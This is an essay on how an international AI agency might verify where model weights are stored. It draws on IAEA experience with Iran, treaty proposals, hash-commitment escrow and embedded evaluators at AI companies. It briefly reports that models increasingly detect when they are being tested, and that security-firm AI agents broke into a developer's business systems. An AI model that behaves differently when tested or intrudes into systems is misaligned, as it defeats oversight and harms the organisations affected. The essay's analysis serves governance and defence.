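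Case-by-case inspections worked better for a time. Iran proposed them in August 2025, and although the agency never gave up its right to inspect on notice, in practice Iran decided whether to allow each visit. Inspectors reached 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities this way. But the state chooses which sites inspectors see, so a government hiding HEU in a tunnel would lose nothing by showing them a research reactor. Iran could also end the visits at any time.

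The agency also offered to change its procedures. In February 2026 it proposed to examine the design papers for the Isfahan plant at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so that inspectors could learn about the plant before visiting the site, which Iran said had been attacked. The offer seems sensible, but Iran had still not shown the agency the papers by November.

Iran's latest terms for resuming inspections depend on what other governments do, which the agency cannot control. In Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), Iran, China and Russia call for an end to attacks, the removal of all threats and credible assurances that neither will return. The terms also leave unclear who would decide that the threat had ended, and Israel or the United States could block inspections indefinitely by making another threat.

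All these compromises changed when Iran would report or how inspectors would work. None of those described in the agency's published reports changed who would read the results, which was Iran's main concern in November 2026. The Board could amend GOV/2025/71 so that the agency received and checked the locations but told governments only the quantities and whether it had verified them. Board members would then have to trust the agency on a matter that many would rather check themselves. If Iran still refused to report the locations, the American seat on the Board would no longer explain the refusal.

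## What a register of model weight locations would contain and expose

An international AI agency would face Iran's objection if it recorded where states keep the weights of powerful models. Some governments with access to its records could attack those sites, and their companies might want the models. No such agency seems to exist yet, but several proposals published since 2025 are detailed enough to show what information it might request and what a thief could learn from it.

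### Why an agreement might need locations

Most proposed agreements focus on stopping states from training new models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can watch the chips and largely ignore the weights. Once a dangerous model exists, watching the chips this way is no longer enough, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

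In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that mainly restricts training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a long halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. They warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, by more intrusive means. In August 2025 they did not think it obvious that running existing models would do much to bring superintelligence closer. Models have become far more capable since then, so an agreement negotiated today would have more reason to cover existing ones.

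Preventing theft is another reason for a register. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states cooperate on AI as they did under the NPT to keep fissile material from terrorists, and it includes securing model weights in that work. An outside body checking how well a state guards its models would first have to know where the copies are.

An AI agency might also need to test models. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), authorities would need access to any model they wanted to evaluate. With a register, they would at least know which models to ask for.

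Satellites cannot replace these declarations, because a satellite image shows a data centre's cooling equipment but not which model runs inside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), explains that states can broadly track each other's investment in chips and power but cannot reliably find out what another state computes.

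### What the proposals would require

The MIRI draft contains a register of chips rather than model weights. Each state would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list would give the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available. States would submit it within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

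That register would not show which models the chips run, but the draft does let the AI agency demand copies of some models, both during training and at the end. This power covers training runs of more than 10^22 arithmetic operations, which must be monitored. Runs of more than 10^24 are banned, so the copied models would mostly be small. That upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

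An appendix to the draft comes much closer to a weight-location register. It describes a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, in which the United States and China build up to the full agreement in stages. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centres. The disclosures would exclude the weights themselves, but a system cannot run without its weights, so listing where each system runs would largely reveal where its weights are.

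Other proposals differ in how much they would disclose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would include weights, data and training code in a state's declarations, but have the verifier check them with technology that keeps their contents confidential. They consider declaring who owns AI chips less sensitive than declaring what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues list a "model registry" and a "model tenancy ledger attestation" among their other verification mechanisms.

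*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) adapts the IAEA's physical inventory listing into a confidential report on all the hardware at a data centre. The report would include data storage units but not the models stored on them. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve in the short term because it needs a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists.

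Nothing published since suggests that this has changed. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) still had to assume an agreement in order to discuss how it might end. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states did not yet have the technology to verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make verification possible.

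### How weights differ from uranium

| Property | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of a theft | Less material in the store | None in the inventory; the original is still there |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's planning figure | One complete copy |
| Movement | By vehicle, in a container | Over a network, within hours |
| Number of places | Each gram is in one place | Often several places at once |
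| Physical signs | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can wipe off a surface | None that distinguish one storage drive from another |
| Recovery | Police can seize it and weigh it | Nobody can prove that no other copy remains |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | Commercial value falls as better models appear |
| What else a user needs | A weapons workshop | Chips and electricity |

The most important difference from nuclear material is that copying weights leaves no shortage, so a material balance would not reveal a theft. If a company declares six copies of a model and somebody secretly makes a seventh, inspectors would still count the six that were declared.

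A cheating state would have the same advantage. To build a secret stock of enriched uranium, a state has to divert declared material or find uranium elsewhere and enrich it, and each step may leave evidence. Secretly copying a model takes nothing away from the declared copies, so a register could be correct about every copy it lists and still omit the most important one.

Weights also move much faster. A one-terabyte model sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would arrive in a little over two hours (8,000 seconds). If the owner updated the register every 90 days, as the MIRI draft requires for chips, the model could move hundreds of times between updates. The agency could ask for updates within the hour, but a more current register would also be more useful to anyone who stole it.

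*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that unauthorised copying of a model that takes up terabytes may be somewhat easier to notice than copying of smaller files. But companies routinely move very large files, so a large transfer alone is fairly weak evidence of unauthorised copying.

Recovery is an even bigger problem for weights. A state that loses uranium might get it back, and can weigh what it recovers to see if anything is missing. A company that finds its stolen weights on someone else's server can delete that copy but can't know whether the thief made others. Reporting the theft would still let other governments prepare for misuse of the model, but it would seldom lead to full recovery.

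Unlike uranium locations, weight locations may not need to stay secret for decades. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rival who learned where a leading model was stored two years ago might gain very little. A model that can help somebody do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon, is an exception because it would still be able to do so after better models had appeared.

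### Which nuclear assumptions survive

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, concludes that researchers use the analogy for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. That seems right here, because comparing them shows which parts of nuclear safeguards would work for AI and which would need replacing.

Accounting works for chips because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, each chip can carry a serial number, and removing a chip from a building reduces the number left there. An inspector could draw up a balance for chips much as the IAEA does for plutonium. Since a model needs chips to run, accounting for them also gives some control over undeclared copies of a model.

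The thresholds in the MIRI draft are designed to catch training, which needs far more hardware than running a single copy of a model. A cluster of sixteen H100 chips is just small enough to stay off the chip register, and its 1,280 gigabytes of memory could roughly hold a one-terabyte model, so somebody could run a copy there. The AI agency would need a lower threshold to find such copies, but Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

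Seals would work for some copies. If a company stores a model on a disconnected drive in a sealed container, an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has touched the drive since the last inspection. A seal shows less about a copy that answers users' requests, because its server sends out data all day. An intact seal on the server cabinet would show that nobody had removed the hardware, but not that nobody had copied the weights.

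The significant quantity is harder to transfer to AI. The IAEA can plan around 25 kg because physicists know roughly what a weapon needs, while an AI agency would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to list. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an inspector who is less capable than the inspected party can still verify physical material, but not an AI's capabilities. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats test results as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

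Scher and colleagues use the amount of training computation as a substitute for capability. This measure is easy to define but goes out of date. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model could match one on the list with about one twenty-seventh of the computation and fall far below the threshold. The draft tries to slow this decline by restricting research.

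A register also works only for models whose owners keep the weights private, since copies of published weights could be on any number of computers. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft's upper training limit. Many of them have open weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those.

### A fictional entry

The entry below adapts the IAEA's physical inventory listing to a model. The model, company and data centre are invented.

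| Field | Fictional entry | What a verifier learns | What a thief or attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Larch-3, unreleased, one terabyte | Which rules apply, and which model to test | That the model exists and may be worth stealing |
| Owner | Corvane Systems | Who must answer questions | Whose security stands in the way |
| Data centre | Eastmere, hall 2 | Where to send inspectors | Which building to watch or attack |
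| Copies | Six: five running at Eastmere, one in an offline archive elsewhere | Whether the declared chips fit the declared use | How many copies there are, and that they are in two places |
| Purpose | Internal AI research | Whether the agreement allows the use | What Corvane is working on, and how important the model is to it |

The address is probably the least secret part of the entry. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. A foreign government might therefore already know about Eastmere, but it might not know that Larch-3 runs there rather than at any of a hundred other large data centres. Listing the model with the address reveals more than listing either alone, which is an example of the aggregation problem.

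For Corvane, the model's name may be more sensitive than its location. Everyone expects an enrichment plant to contain enriched uranium, but competitors and foreign governments may not know that Larch-3 exists. They would learn more from the model's purpose, since knowing that a company uses its best model for internal research reveals something about its plans. A verifier also needs to know the purpose, because an agreement may allow a company to run a model for customers but not to develop more powerful AI with it.

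The entry would be little help to a thief trying to copy the weights, who would still have to get past all of Corvane's defences. The agency would have no reason to ask for passwords, encryption keys or details of Corvane's network, just as the IAEA does not ask how many guards a plant has.

The register would be more useful to an attacker who wanted to destroy the model than to a thief. A thief needs only one copy, but someone who bombed Eastmere would leave the archived copy intact, and Corvane could restore the model from it. The attacker therefore needs the complete list of copies, which the register contains. An attacker who only wanted to disable Corvane's chips would need just the data centre's address, which a chip register would already contain.

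### Whether the agency would become a prime target

Someone who wants the weights would do better to attack the company, which has the model itself, but the AI agency would be the better target for someone who wants to learn about every company at once. A spy who got into the register could compare all the listed models, see which countries were ahead, and look for the copies with the weakest protection, rather than just learning about Larch-3 from Corvane's files.

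Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of leaking the locations of their models, and that these leaks are unrelated. On average, one company's locations would leak every five years, and there would be practically no chance of all ten leaking in the same year. Now suppose an agency also holds all the locations and has its own 2% chance per year of leaking them. The average number of companies exposed per year would double, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of all ten being exposed in the same year would rise from almost nothing to 2%.

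These figures are invented, and the assumption that leaks are unrelated is doubtful. AI companies may rely on the same suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's software could expose several of them. Risk may therefore already be concentrated, and the agency would concentrate it further.

### The security incidents of October 2026

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a recent intrusion through such a supplier. AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, used third-party software to get into the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into sales, personnel and IT systems, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

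AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of news coverage, adds that the exposed information included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had closed the access the same day.

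In the other case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September connected to the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). Officials allege an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). In November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

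Neither incident is known to have exposed model weights. That is mildly reassuring about how the two companies store them, but it is weak evidence that weights are safe from a government, because a foreign intelligence service would not have told Anthropic what it had found, as Cathedral did.

The incidents are more worrying for information about weight locations. Someone at each company would have to complete the register, probably in ordinary office software after a few meetings and messages about what to write. Cathedral's agents reached meeting notes and office messages, and the device in the OpenAI case was in a room where executives talk. A company could therefore protect its weights well and still leak their locations. An AI agency would have its own office software, suppliers and employees, and might have less money for security than the companies it oversees.

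### Member states as readers and attackers

Better computer security would not protect the register from governments that receive it lawfully. The MIRI draft requires the AI agency to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its governing council. If France registered its chip clusters, both countries would get the list, but France would have no general right to see theirs.

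Scher and colleagues' reason for this is that they do not expect either power to trust an international body's conclusions without checking them, and an agreement that either refused to join would be of little use. But both countries have capable intelligence services and AI companies that could benefit from a rival's models. In principle, the IAEA gives its Board of Governors only the information the Board needs.

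The draft also differs from the NPT in authorising any party, as a last resort, to use cyber operations or military force against AI hardware if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips in declared places partly because this makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A register would then openly serve, in part, as a list of targets.

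This may deter cheating, since a government that has declared its data centres knows that others can destroy them. It would also strengthen Iran's argument for withholding locations. A state that kept to the agreement would still have to worry about another party misreading the evidence. The draft provides for a review of each attack and for measures against an attacker that acted without good reason, but the United States and China would both have to approve any measure.

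Scher and colleagues also seem too confident about the penalties for leaks. They write that IAEA staff "face criminal penalties", but legal immunity and gaps in national law make prosecution difficult.

The greatest danger in the draft is that the agency could collect copies of models, which a thief could steal and run without getting past the owner's defences. One article bars parties from obtaining models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another requires the agency to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If the agency took a copy of a finished model, it could not obey both. The draft already permits the agency to avoid this conflict by testing the model at a monitored data centre and keeping no copy.

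## How an AI agency could verify locations while holding less

An AI agency could check the locations of weights without storing the full list of them, just as it would check the models without keeping them. Its inspectors would still need to be able to check any location. The IAEA already leaves some documents with their owners, and nuclear researchers have designed a way for a state to commit to a complete list while showing only part of it.

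### Nuclear rules worth copying, and their gaps

An AI treaty would probably begin with a duty of confidentiality, as the IAEA's agreements do. That duty needs backing in national law. The American draft declaration of 2009 carried a marking with no legal force, and it was printed anyway. An AI treaty could require every party to treat the agency's markings like its own and to punish officials who ignore them. It should also require governments that receive reports to keep them confidential, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does and the IAEA's model agreements do not.

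Under these rules, a governing council could still ask for too much. The IAEA's Board ordered quarterly reports on the locations of Iran's uranium during a dispute with Iran. An AI treaty could settle beforehand what the council receives, such as the number of entries inspectors checked and how many were false. Members could read an address only after a separate vote, and only in a secure room. The United States and China, which would receive everything under the MIRI draft, might well reject these limits.

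The IAEA's remedies are also weak, because a state harmed by a leak can seek arbitration but would struggle to prove where the leak came from. An AI agency could give each reader a slightly different version of a report, so that a leaked copy would show whose it was. An independent commission, like the one South Korea proposed for the IAEA in 1996, could investigate leaks so that the agency did not have to judge itself. Because an owner can move weights much faster than stored plutonium, the most useful remedy may be to require the agency to warn the owner immediately.

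States will also want a say over who inspects them. An AI treaty could cap the number of inspectors a state may refuse and require each to be replaced by someone with the same expertise, so that a state can't remove the best experts, as Iran did. The case for vetting inspectors is stronger than in the nuclear field, because many qualified people will have worked for a rival AI company or will hope to. A waiting period before inspectors can join a rival company would help.

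The other two rules, managed access and examining records on the owner's premises, keep information out of the agency's files. Both stop working when the state refuses to let inspectors in, as the IAEA found at Fordow, and even a cooperative state may disagree with the agency about whether inspectors have seen enough. Agreeing beforehand on a test that settles this question would help, and cryptography offers some tests of this kind.

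### Committing to a list without showing it

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed the escrow in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea feared that if the talks collapsed, the Americans would leave with a list of targets. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already explored a version for warheads, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the escrow among the tools for an AI agreement.

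The method relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text, or find two texts that share a code. For a register of model weights, it would work like this:

1. The state writes an entry for each place that holds the weights, such as "Larch-3, Eastmere hall 2, five copies".
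2. It adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the two together.
3. It hashes the resulting codes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one code remains.
4. It deposits this top code with the agency and keeps the entries and random numbers at home.
5. Inspectors pick an entry. The state shows them the entry, its random number and the few other codes they need to recompute the top code.
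6. If the result matches the deposit, the state has not changed the entry since it made the deposit. The inspectors then visit the place to see whether the entry is true.

The random numbers are essential because locations are easy to guess. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of only 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over North Korea. Without random numbers, a computer could hash a likely entry for every point in a moment and look for matches.

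The pairing lets the state reveal one entry at a time. If it hashed the whole list together, it would have to reveal the whole list to prove anything about one site. To prove one entry in a list of 100, padded with blanks to 128, it supplies only seven other codes, which reveal nothing about the other sites.

Philippe and colleagues add two refinements. Inspectors supply a random number for the state to include in its commitment, which proves that the commitment is new, because the state could only have made it after receiving the number. The state can also divide an entry into layers and reveal them at different times. It might first reveal that a site stores warheads, and reveal how many only just before the inspection. Layers would suit AI well because inspectors could check how many copies of a model a hall holds and leave the model's purpose sealed until they had a reason to ask.

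The North Korean plan assumes that the state agrees not to move anything between sites, while satellites monitor traffic. Satellites would not detect weights being moved, but a state could deposit a new top code every hour. A top code can be as short as 32 bytes, so a year's worth would take up about 280 kilobytes (8,760 × 32 bytes). Inspectors could then ask where Larch-3 was at three in the morning on a particular date and compare the answer with the data centre's logs. Unlike an hourly list of addresses, the codes would be useless to a thief.

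Hashing could also provide the agreed test for managed access. Inspectors at two declared sites could give both servers the same fresh random number and have each server hash it together with the entire weights file. If the hashes match, both servers very probably had access to the same file, and the inspectors have not read any of it. The test is weaker evidence of location, since a server with a fast connection might fetch the file, or just the hash, from somewhere else. The technique is simpler for paper records. An inspector at a plant like Fordow could leave with a hash of the design questionnaire instead of a copy.

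A newer proposal, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove that sealed data obeys a rule without opening it. For instance, a state could prove that its entries add up to no more than 50 copies of a model. But the proof covers only the entries, so someone still has to inspect the halls. If the state entered five copies for a hall that holds nine, the proof would still succeed.

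### Catching false entries

Suppose a state has declared 100 sites, five of the entries are false, and a visit always exposes a false entry. Inspectors open 20 entries at random and visit each site. The state avoids detection only if all five false entries are among the 80 that stay closed.

The chance that the first false entry is among those 80 is 80/100. If it is, the chance for the next is 79/99, and so on. For all five:

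(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore 1 − 0.32, or about 68%. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to open 45 entries, nearly half the list. If only one entry were false, opening 20 would catch it 20% of the time.

Repeating the inspections makes detection much more likely. If inspectors drew a fresh 20 every quarter and the same five entries stayed false, they would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one within a year. But by the end of that year they would have seen about 59 of the 100 sites. The agency could destroy its notes after confirming each entry, though its inspectors would remember some of the locations. An agency that starts out knowing almost no locations will gradually learn most of them, unless the models move.

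The calculation holds only if the draw is random. Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to prefer choosing the order itself, starting with sites the Americans already know about. That might be acceptable early in a negotiation, but a state that picks the sites can leave the false entries until last.

UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a way for a state to show that it is keeping to a missile limit even without a treaty partner. The state deposits a protected declaration of its silos, a public random number generator picks some of them, and satellites check that those silos are empty. At an AI agency, public random numbers would also protect the inspected state, because an official who wanted to know where one particular model was could not steer the draw towards it.

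### Undeclared sites

None of this finds a site that the state left off the list. Inspectors draw only from the 100 entries, so they could open all of them without picking the secret site.

Philippe and colleagues partly address this by giving every point on the map an entry, which either describes a site or records that nothing is there. If the Americans suspected that a valley contained a site, they could name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. Inspectors would visit later if the entry described a site, and a special inspection would follow if it recorded that nothing was there. A state that had hidden something there could not claim that it had meant to declare it, because the deposited entry would show that it had declared the location empty.

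Someone still has to suspect the right place. Opening 1,000 of the 151,200 points at random would have less than a 1% chance of including a particular secret site, and even then that point would show only the word "nothing".

The map is even less useful for AI, because a secret copy of Larch-3 could run in an ordinary office building or in the same hall as the declared copies. The agency could find it more easily by tracking chips or hearing from an employee than by asking about coordinates.

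Questions about particular places also reveal information. A government with a list of 20 suspected halls could ask about each and learn which guesses were right. The agency would need to limit the number of questions, require grounds for each, and keep the answers to itself.

### Resident inspectors at AI companies

An inspector who works inside the company can read the full list there and take nothing away. Every day, they could compare the company's storage records with the latest deposited code and tell headquarters only whether the two matched. They might also hear about an undeclared copy.

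Two American companies have recently chosen to let in outside assessors. The assessors examine the safety of models, not the location of weights, but the terms of their access give some idea of what a company will accept. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

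A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for Transluce come from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), and those for Apollo come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

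| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Selected models and training records, for four months |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
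| What the assessor may reveal about redactions | That they happened, and whether its findings depend on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions |

METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and stated that, except where noted, no redactions mattered to its conclusions. How much the right to redact matters may therefore depend on the subject.

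A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

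A location register should cause fewer disputes of this kind. Readers can understand a finding that three of 20 entries were false without knowing any addresses, but they would struggle to judge a finding about the speed of Anthropic's research without the figures behind it. An agency could therefore let owners redact addresses from its public reports and adopt METR's right to disclose when a redaction affects a conclusion.

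Other terms would suit an AI agency less well. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and supplies the devices they use on site. A company that supplies an inspector's computer may be able to see what the inspector searches for, much as Iran is said to have read the IAEA's questions in advance. The agency's inspectors would need their own equipment, with the same legal protection as the IAEA's equipment.

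Access to employees matters even more for finding undeclared copies. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knew of a secret copy would be unlikely to mention it under those terms. Nightingale researchers also said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

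OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges the lack of standards. That is fair for a first attempt, and neither company had to let outside assessors in.

But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff are too close socially to the people they assess. A treaty could fix the first problem by requiring the state to guarantee access in law. The second would remain, because people who share an office for years tend to become friends. Not keeping most staff permanently, as the IAEA does, might help, but it would send more people who know the locations back into the job market.

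### How long the secrets have to last

The locations of most models lose their value fairly quickly, but some models will remain dangerous, and an offline archive may stay in the same vault for many years. The agency should therefore assume that some entries need protection for decades. Few people can predict which codes will still be secure by then, and recent news has made this harder.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal version of its model Claude had found the results, which include a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but will probably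 improve.

There are also unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers them separate from the lattice papers. The discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders cannot be sure which methods are at risk, but the advice to switch suggests they are older public-key systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer would break anyway.

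| Method | What an agency would use it for | What it relies on | Affected by the published lattice attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Deposited codes | Hash functions such as SHA-3 | No |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Sending keys; signing reports | Lattice problems | Not broken, but the most exposed |
| RSA and elliptic curves | The same, in older systems | Factoring and related problems | No, but they need replacing |
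| Shared-key encryption such as AES | Locking a stored file | A secret key that both sides already have | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proving totals | Varies with the design | Only designs that use lattices |

The deposited codes perform well here, and their failure would do less damage than a failure of encryption. Someone who copies an encrypted register today can store it and decrypt it if the method is later broken. The agency cannot protect that copy by switching to a better method.

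The more likely failure of a hash commitment is a collision, in which somebody finds two texts with the same code. A cheating state could then swap one declaration for another, but nobody would learn a location. Philippe and colleagues point out that experts had expected a collision in SHA-1, an older hash function, for many years before one was found. They suggest combining two hash functions, so the commitment holds as long as either one does, and making new commitments if doubts arise.

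The secrecy of the entries can last even longer. If the state adds a 512-bit random number to each entry and the code has 256 bits, about 2^256 random numbers would produce the same code for every possible entry. Even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which entry was the real one, provided the hash function scrambles its input as well as it should. The state still has to protect its own copies of the entries and random numbers, because an ordinary burglary would expose the entries however strong the code is.

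### The case for holding more

An agency that holds only codes has to ask the state for the locations themselves, which may take too long in an emergency. If thieves copied a model that could help make a biological weapon, the agency might need to know within the hour where every legitimate copy runs, to tell a stolen copy from a declared one. A cooperative state could answer quickly, but if the state did not cooperate, the agency could not recover the locations from the codes.

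If Iran had, for example, deposited a code in June 2025 committing it to the locations of its uranium stores, it could not have changed its account since, and no Board member would have learned an address. But inspectors would still not know where the uranium is, and the commitment would be useful only if Iran eventually opened it.

Holding little information also makes it harder for the agency to look for hidden copies, because an analyst cannot compare a sealed declaration with other evidence. With a full register, an analyst might notice that a data centre uses ten times the electricity its declared models need.

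The comparison depends mostly on chips and electricity, which weakens this objection. The agency could keep a readable register of chips, which is less sensitive, and leave the model entries sealed. If a building looked suspicious, a resident inspector could compare its chips with the sealed entries on the spot. Neither this check nor a full register would catch a copy hidden on a few unregistered chips.

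The problem of speed is harder. One compromise is for the state to encrypt an emergency copy of the list with a shared-key method such as AES, then split the key among seven holders so that any five can open the list together but four learn nothing. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of losing its share to a spy over some period, the chance of a spy collecting at least five would be about 1 in 5,700. In practice the losses might well be related, for example if several holders used the same supplier to store their shares.

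Inspectors would have to check that the encrypted list matched the deposited code, perhaps by watching the state prepare both. Otherwise, a cheating state could encrypt a blank page instead of the list. The treaty would also have to define an emergency, and the parties would have to agree on the seven holders. Any three holders could block an opening, so a cheating state would need only three allies among them.
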